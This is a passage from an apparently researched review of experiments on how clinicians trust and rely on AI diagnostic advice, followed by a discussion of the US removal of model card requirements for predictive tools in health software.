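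In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. The researchers told everyone roughly how accurate the system was, then varied what else they learned before rating the predictions. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw examples in which the system was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

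Only the group that learned of the limitation differed at all reliably from the group with no examples. The difference appeared in people's ratings of individual predictions but not in a general questionnaire about trust, and even in the ratings it was inconsistent. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the system's real performance. The effect on how well they matched was significant for three of the six measures when people rated trust, and for four when they estimated accuracy. Whether the examples showed the system at its most or least confident made hardly any difference.

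Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they had learned beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, and the information for about 3%. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured the match. The system did better on some sets of cases than on others, so people who gave every set the same trust rating would match its performance closely on one set and poorly on another. In the trust ratings themselves, the two influences were about equal, at 6% and 5%.

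People did not get better at judging the system as they worked through the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them which predictions were right. Physicians can have the same difficulty even when they see relevant evidence. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a treatment worked equally well for two groups of patients, contrary to an AI's classification, but the physicians kept trusting the AI. In the second, the treatment did not work for anybody, and the physicians did not notice. Experience with a tool therefore cannot dependably replace information about its accuracy.

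### Explanations of single predictions

Other researchers have tried telling clinicians why a tool made a prediction, hoping that a doctor who sees bad reasons will reject the prediction. But a plausible explanation could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger the "white box paradox".

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians, using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with an explanation, which was a chest X-ray with the areas the model had used highlighted.

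The explanations were meant to make the bias visible. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its explanation highlighted body fat. Another diagnosed pneumonia based on age. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that it highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, and that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

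| AI input | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73% without AI. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, gives the figures for the standard model. Explanations improved accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.2 points with the biased one, and either difference could easily be due to chance. If the explanations had exposed the bias, the second gain should have been much larger. Clinicians who saw explanations from the biased model were still nine points less accurate than without AI.

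The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, which had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. It compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI assistant. A "local" explanation put a box around the suspicious part of the image. A "global" explanation showed a similar X-ray from an earlier case to illustrate how the system reached its conclusions.

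When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box, and agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong.

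The boxes were still better on average in this experiment. The advice was right in three quarters of the cases, so overall accuracy was about 75% with boxes and 70% with comparison images. If the figures are taken at face value, boxes would do better for any tool that was right more than a quarter of the time. But the gain came entirely from doctors accepting correct advice more often. A hospital mainly worried about the tool's mistakes would get no protection from the boxes, and its doctors might check the tool's advice less.

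Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than none. The assistant also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94% for each case. The researchers had chosen this number at random, so, unlike the traffic light in the Pakistani trial, it could not have helped anyone find the errors. They also introduced the assistant to physicians as comparable to an expert, which may have made its wrong advice more persuasive.

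An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons tested AI predictions with and without explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that the neurosurgeons were right on 82.5% of brain scans without AI and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The neurosurgeons did the three conditions in sequence, so practice could have contributed to the later scores, but the maps still added very little.

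### Lists of diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

Doctors may find a language model's written explanation easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with advice given as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

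Radiologists were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with a list. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reasoning, which they say helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct.

The figures on how often radiologists followed the advice support only part of that explanation. The ranges in the table cover both cases where the model's explanation was sound and cases where it was faulty. For the list, "right" and "followed" refer to its first diagnosis.

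| Format | Model was right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a list, but no safer than a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with full reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with almost none. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice, without clearly increasing over-reliance. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence that they used the reasoning to catch mistakes.

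The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so these radiologists had better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which the model was equally accurate in all three formats. Radiologists were right in 94% of those cases with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases in which the format most affected the advice.

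The list performed badly when the model was wrong. When the explanation was faulty, radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis more often (80%) than a right one (75%). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors take five named options to be complete and stop considering others. In one case, a woman had a melanoma that had started in her eye and spread. The list offered metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory conditions, but not melanoma, which both of the other formats mentioned.

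This is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. A list of alternatives may help only when doctors write it themselves.

The percentages for wrong advice, however, come from few cases. Of the 20 cases, the model was wrong in four when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list. The cases it got wrong were not all the same across formats, and some errors are easier to spot than others. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without the advice. The large gap between the list and the other formats is probably real, but small differences in that column mean little.

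Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, even though results differed between formats. This is another reason to be cautious about designing explanations around what clinicians say they want. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so in this experiment radiologists lost accuracy by rejecting its correct advice. With a less accurate model, catching its errors would matter more.

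### Advice labelled as human or AI

Clinicians could also use the source of the advice as a clue to its quality. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving physicians the same diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that wrong advice in their experiment made physicians less accurate whichever label it had.

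The finding suggests that excessive faith in machines is only part of the reason for over-reliance. Physicians may also accept a computer's wrong diagnosis because it is plausible and checking it takes effort, much as they would accept a colleague's. If so, a "generated by AI" label will do little to protect patients, because physicians can't learn from it how accurate the source is or whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

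### Which information helped clinicians reject wrong advice

A warning about the particular case is the most promising way to help clinicians reject wrong advice. The evidence for it is still limited, because Qazi and colleagues combined the warning with a general accuracy figure and reported a single score for good and bad advice. No experiment described here shows that a general accuracy figure alone makes clinicians better at spotting errors. The Kyoto study can't rule out such a benefit, because it was small and unclear about what the cardiologists knew.

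Explanations have mostly helped clinicians accept correct advice. Boxes on X-rays and step-by-step reasoning both had this effect. Highlighted images barely reduced the harm from a biased model, and lists of diagnoses seem to have made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

Structured summaries describe a tool in general, so they can't flag an individual error, but they can describe when errors are likely. For example, a nurse can check at the bedside whether the Model Facts warning about earlier episodes of sepsis applies to a patient. Ventura and colleagues tested a warning about a system's limitation with members of the public and got modest results, but their participants couldn't tell whether the system would misjudge a given photograph. A warning that clinicians can check against an individual patient might work better, and researchers could test it with the kind of planted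 errors that Qazi and colleagues used.

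## Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Many experiments that give clinicians some wrong advice include no warning or explanation, so they show how clinicians use advice without that help. The most informative ones record answers before and after the advice, so researchers can count how many answers the advice changed.

### Two scores for reliance

Relative AI reliance is the share of initially incorrect answers that clinicians correct after receiving correct advice, so a low score means under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that they keep after receiving incorrect advice, so a low score means over-reliance.

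Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients and gets 70 right, and an AI tool then judges the same patients and gets 80 right. The tool corrects the doctor on 20 patients and is wrong on 10 that the doctor got right. Neither score includes the other 70 patients, for whom the doctor and the tool were both right or both wrong.

If the doctor corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers, relative AI reliance is 60%. If the doctor keeps seven of the ten right answers, relative self-reliance is 70%. The doctor gains 12 right answers and loses three, finishing with 79.

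| How the doctor uses the advice | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Follows some of it, as above | 12 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 79 |
| Always knows who is right | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 90 |

A doctor can get 100% on one score by always switching to the tool's answer, or on the other by never switching. Neither takes any judgement, so the scores mean little unless they are read together. They also don't show how often each situation arises. In this example, the doctor used some judgement but still did slightly worse than someone who copied all the tool's answers, because the tool was right much more often than the doctor.

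### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Both scores appear in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the experiment with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist judged 24 pictures of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's placement and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it misjudge five of the 24.

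| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 10%, and relative self-reliance was 86%. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. If they had copied the AI every time, their accuracy would have been 79%.

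The dermatologists resisted nearly all advice, so their score of 86% is not good evidence that they could spot wrong advice. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, which is more often than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. The scoring may partly explain this difference. Any slider position near the middle counted as wrong, so a small move could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a doctor on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle zone to become right. Judged by how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice, but the average move was only about a tenth of the distance to the AI's answer.

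In these counts, the amount of over-reliance also depends heavily on how it is defined. After wrong advice, the dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. In 543 of those cases, their first answer had also been wrong. The broader definition counts all 625 cases, while the narrower one counts only the 82 in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one after the advice.

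Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their wrong answers but also gave up more of their right ones. Trust seems to have made them more willing to change their answers without helping them judge when they should. Its influence was also weak. The researchers write that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but their test statistic implies about 6%.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and changed their answers less. The effect of experience that operated through trust was tiny, about one percentage point on each score for every ten years of experience. Their greater reliance on their own judgment was not obviously justified, since before seeing the advice, those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time and those with less 63.5%.

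All the dermatologists knew the AI's overall accuracy, and most still ignored it. The experiment had no group without that figure, so it can't show whether the figure had any effect. The dermatologists also got no feedback until the end, and may not have realised the AI was more accurate than they were.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Before they tested traffic-light warnings, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 of how much a language model's errors affect doctors. They reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically, each had 75 minutes for six vignettes. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could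 consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The averages also include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the others.

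The training evidently did not prevent all of the doctors' errors. It may still have helped, but only a comparison with untrained doctors could show whether it did.

Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, so it does not compare bad advice with no advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 85%, the errors did harm, but if they would have scored 73%, the second group lost only the benefit of good advice. Another trial by Qazi's team suggests that this benefit can be large. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, cite its results as 71.4% for doctors with a language model and 42.6% for those without. The cases and doctors may have been quite different in the two trials, so this is only weak evidence, but advice with errors in half the cases could conceivably be better than none.

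An older experiment, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), did include a condition without advice. Clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments for fictional patients were right 35.7% of the time with no recommendation, 38.4% with a correct one and 29.9% with an incorrect one. Compared with no recommendation, only the drop with incorrect advice was statistically significant.

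### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. A doctor given a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion would probably do worse too. "Automation bias" implies that doctors check advice less because it is automated, but nobody in the trial got the same errors from another source.

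An experiment could settle this by varying the label and the accuracy of the advice separately. Some doctors would see recommendations labelled as ChatGPT's, others would see the same words attributed to a colleague, and a control group would get no advice. Half the recommendations under each label would be wrong. If the errors did more harm under the AI label, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they did equal harm, the objection would be right. Comparing both groups with the control group would show how much of the effect came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from the lack of correct advice. Researchers would also want to record how carefully doctors checked each recommendation, because doctors could score the same under both labels for different reasons.

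The limited evidence available supports the objection. In Gaube and colleagues' study, physicians did worse after wrong advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found two in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often if they thought it came from a person.

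If doctors trust AI in particular too readily, training on its weaknesses should help. If they trust colleagues just as readily, hospitals would do better to make all advice easier to check.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept trusting a wrong AI classification even though they had the evidence to correct it. In each of the two experiments, they decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. The AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

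| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

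In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the AI's incorrect classification look right. They gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician had to compare only the patients who received the drug to discover the mistake, because those patients recovered equally often in both groups.

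The second experiment did not have this problem, because 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physician gave them the drug. But physicians had to pay attention to untreated patients to discover that the drug was useless, and the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective.

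Trust did not explain who followed the classification. Only the first experiment measured trust, and in it physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not treat patients differently from those who considered it less reliable. The result with dermatologists was different, although trust had little influence there either.

The researchers accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible in the physicians' situation. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. The researchers find it harder to excuse the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In practice, doctors would know more about their patients but would usually see outcomes much later and less completely, so learning from them would probably be harder still.

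### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, but it can do more harm. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than nearly two thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Compared with the statistically best way of combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same image and could contain the same mistake. The AI is now old, but the experiment was early evidence that giving doctors a more accurate tool may not make them more accurate.

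In a more recent trial (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*), 50 radiologists and 75 less expert readers looked for bleeding on 50 head scans, with AI advice that was correct 80% of the time. Under-reliance was again the larger problem, as rejecting correct advice reduced their accuracy more than following incorrect advice did.

That result depends on how often the AI was right, because readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. If the AI had been right only half the time, over-reliance could easily have been the larger problem.

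Bentegeac and colleagues found less under-reliance with GPT-5, a newer language model. They randomly assigned 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to work through difficult kidney cases with or without GPT-5's suggestions. Those in the AI group listed up to three possible diagnoses, saw the model's suggestion and could then revise their answers.

| | Correct diagnosis among the answers |
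|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The clinicians corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases (48%) where they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, nearly five times the dermatologists' rate. The dermatologists may have changed their answers less often partly because they had only two options and had in effect already rejected the AI's, whereas a kidney specialist may not have thought of a rare disease until GPT-5 suggested it.

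Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group did worse than the clinicians without AI. This may be due to chance, or the AI group may have put less effort into a provisional answer because they knew help was coming. In either case, the fair estimate of the benefit is the 20-point difference between the two groups, not the 32-point rise within the AI group. Low effort would also make relative AI reliance look better than it was, because careless errors are easy to correct.

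Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 69 are probably all of the AI group's initially right answers. About a quarter of the group's first answers were right, and a quarter of its cases comes to about 70. GPT-5 was presumably right as well in many of these cases, so the number of clinicians who had a chance to resist a wrong suggestion must be smaller than 69, perhaps much smaller.

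The benefit of a language model also varies greatly between trials. Bentegeac and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with access to a model scored only two points higher than doctors with just their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. The control group in the kidney trial had no other resources, so GPT-5's help would have looked more valuable than it would be to a doctor with textbooks and search engines.

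### Who benefits and who is misled

In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI. This suggests that hospitals can't rely on seniority to predict which clinicians will use advice well.

A later review by Jackson and colleagues did not clearly show whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. It found nine studies in which AI helped both groups about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. The studies also defined experts differently, some by years in practice and others by level of training.

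Experts may gain less because they make fewer mistakes for a tool to correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists were already so accurate in most cases that the advice could hardly improve their scores. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* (2026) reports a similar pattern for brain scans. A language model helped specialist neuroradiologists only slightly, although it gave better answers when they described the scan to it than when less experienced readers did.

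Another 2026 study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, shows what happened when clinicians of different ranks disagreed with an AI about pictures of the ear.

| Group | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 |

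The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis most often, but they were right less than half of the time when they did, no better than the senior residents. Junior residents were right only one in six times when they rejected it. When clinicians of any rank accepted the AI's diagnosis, they were right 96% of the time. Nearly all of them would have done better to accept it more often, at least with this AI and these pictures.

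A bad tool could reverse this pattern. In August 2026, researchers at Seoul National University Hospital published a study that deliberately included one. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases, choosing each diagnosis from several options. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they worked without help in one session and with one of two language models in another. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%. GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of each image, while GPT-4o had to interpret the image itself.

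AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that greater expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%. If a less expert reader accepted half of the wrong suggestions, a more expert reader would accept about 35%. Readers who were more confident in their own answers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though the effect was smaller.

Higher-quality written reasoning from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions, but also more likely to accept its wrong ones. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a rare tumour of the lining of the lung, and the model wrongly suggested a different cancer. It described the mass on the scan persuasively, and four of the five readers who saw it accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection in a man with diabetes. Three of five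 readers had been wrong beforehand, and all five were right afterwards.

Ten readers are too few to establish the effect of expertise, because one or two unusually careful specialists could produce much of the difference. The cases also came from a teaching collection, which would contain more rare diseases than routine practice. But the finding agrees with two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

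Expertise in the task probably matters more than years in practice. The more experienced dermatologists were no more accurate than their juniors, so their experience was little help in judging when the AI was wrong. A hospital would learn more about who needs protection from a tool's errors by testing people on the task than by looking at when they qualified.

### Confidence without accuracy

Advice can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a tool that charts a patient's predicted risk over time and shows which measurements influenced it. Sixteen clinicians in China judged five patients with AICare and five without. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.71 with the tool and 3.29 without it, a statistically significant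 difference.

The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who predicted which patients with kidney failure would die within a year. They were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it. The tool may have helped, but each clinician judged only five patients in each condition, so together they gave 29 right answers out of 40 with the tool and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score with AICare was also only slightly better than the 70% a clinician would have scored by predicting that everyone would survive, because the published performance figures imply that three of the ten patients died.

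Zhu, Sui and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to clinicians being able to check the data behind each prediction. Senior clinicians did inspect the risk chart more than three times as often as junior ones, although only three juniors had usable screen recordings. One chief physician said she used the tool to see whether her reasoning agreed with the data. But a prediction can have evidence in its favor and still be wrong, so a clinician who looks mainly for agreement can become more certain of a mistake.

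This seems to have happened in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study in which general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions. When the supposed AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice made clinicians' choices noticeably worse but hardly changed their confidence, which they rated at 3.67 without advice and 3.62 after wrong advice. However, Jackson and colleagues found studies in which wrong advice made clinicians less confident, so they sometimes notice that something is wrong.

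In the kidney trial, clinicians were more accurate and more confident when they saw GPT-5's suggestions. Their median confidence was 7 with the suggestions and 6 without them. These clinicians were mostly responding to good advice, while the general practitioners became more confident after bad advice. A doctor's increased confidence after seeing a tool's answer therefore doesn't show by itself whether the advice was good.

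Clinicians' confidence before they see the advice seems to be more informative. The dermatologists who placed their sliders near the ends of the scale, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence, were more often right and less easily swayed by wrong advice. When they were wrong, they were not significantly less likely to accept a correction. Asking clinicians to record their answer and how sure they are before the tool shows its answer would preserve this information, but would take some extra time for every patient.

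## Evidence from routine care

In experiments, researchers hand clinicians the summary, but in routine care clinicians have to find and open it themselves, and there is little evidence on how often they do. A US rule required structured summaries in software that most hospitals use, but the government is now abolishing that requirement, partly because it thinks hardly anyone read them.

### The US model card requirement and its removal

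From January 2025, certified health software had to give users access to the 31 source attributes for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied with it. Such a set is often called a model card.

ONC, the office behind the rule, proposed removing the requirement after it had been in place for about a year. It published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and the final rule, known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), gives the main effective date as 28 December. The proposal would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule cuts 14 and revises seven, according to Healthcare Dive's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC kept its privacy and security criteria, but Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports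 that ONC removed the model cards completely, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage" with the attributes. It also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" one, or that the requirement had improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

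Some of ONC's other reasons were unrelated to readership. It wanted to comply with a presidential order on removing barriers to AI. It also agreed with developers that the requirement burdened innovation, and that it was inconsistent to impose it on certified software but not on similar AI sold by other companies.

ONC seems to have given similar reasons in the final rule. One was that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the change, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost. Neither source gives a count of how often people opened the cards.

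### How good the evidence on readership was

ONC's only cited source for the statement that clinicians lacked time was a letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records. The association sent the letter in April 2025, about 15 weeks after the requirement took effect. Its members had to build and maintain the model cards, so they had an interest in having the requirement removed. When ONC released the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

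The developers may still be right, because clinicians in the Dutch interviews said that they and their colleagues wouldn't have time to read long documents about AI. Developers were well placed to supply better evidence, since software can easily record each time somebody opens a page, but ONC cited no such records.

ONC's statement that it had no public evidence of anyone opening an attribute is only weak evidence that nobody did. Clinicians don't normally report publicly that they have read a model card, and thousands of people could have opened the cards without any developer releasing the figures.

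A year was also a short time for research on the benefits to be published. Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's second sepsis model came out four years after the model did. A study of whether model cards led hospitals to choose better sepsis models could easily take as long.

However, ONC also had little evidence for the requirement when it introduced it. In 2024, it forecast that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years by encouraging hospitals to use more sensitive sepsis models. ONC was entitled to ask whether this was coming true, but it mistook a lack of data for evidence that the forecast had failed.

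Low readership may also have been partly due to how the requirement worked. HIMSS, an association for health IT professionals, explains in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that developers could display the attributes directly, put them behind further clicks or link to them from the software. Some clinicians may have had to search for a card, and others may have had no access to one. Those who opened one could have found the external validation fields blank.

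ONC expects HTI-5 to save developers about $108 million a year, or $1.55 billion at present value, but that estimate covers all 21 changes, so we can't tell from it whether the cards were worth their cost.

### Hospitals as the main readers

Many commenters on the proposal thought ONC was counting the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments opposed the removal, and that some named a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams as the real readers. These teams can read a model card before anyone uses the tool on a patient and later compare the developer's statements with the tool's performance, while clinicians on a night shift would have little reason to open the card.

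In a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta described findings from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendors had built the models, and reported that vendors often withheld important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

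This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information. It is weaker evidence that model cards supplied it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, and Bonta gives no example of a hospital that rejected or changed a tool after reading a card. He also cites a survey by CHAI, the coalition behind the applied model card, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of an organisation that promotes transparency, and their rating it as important does not show that they read model cards.

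Bonta's legal argument is more persuasive. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The source attributes included some of this information, which one compliance officer could use to check every tool in a hospital. The hospital would benefit even if no doctor opened a card.

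He also argued that if providers found the cards difficult to use, ONC should improve them instead of abolishing them. He pointed out that cards with inadequate or misleading information would be nearly useless, and mentioned a healthcare AI company that had settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. Because developers write their own model cards, a dishonest developer could put the same false claims on the card, although the hospital could at least hold it to a written statement.

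The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes warnings that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified health records. Hospitals can still ask for the same information, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have to accept whatever information the supplier provides if it has only one realistic choice.

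ONC accepted a very similar argument about privacy and security. According to Gayed, it kept those criteria after healthcare providers objected that without them, hospitals would have to check for themselves that software had the required features. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they are the least able to get such features written into a contract. Gayed thinks ONC was right to keep these criteria and to let developers and their customers decide how to explain AI. But hospitals can't easily check a model's training data themselves either, so the same argument seems to apply to model cards.

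Healthcare organisations also wanted the health department's support in governing and evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). This suggests that the demand for information was real, but not that the 31 attributes were the best way to meet it.

### How hospitals evaluate predictive models

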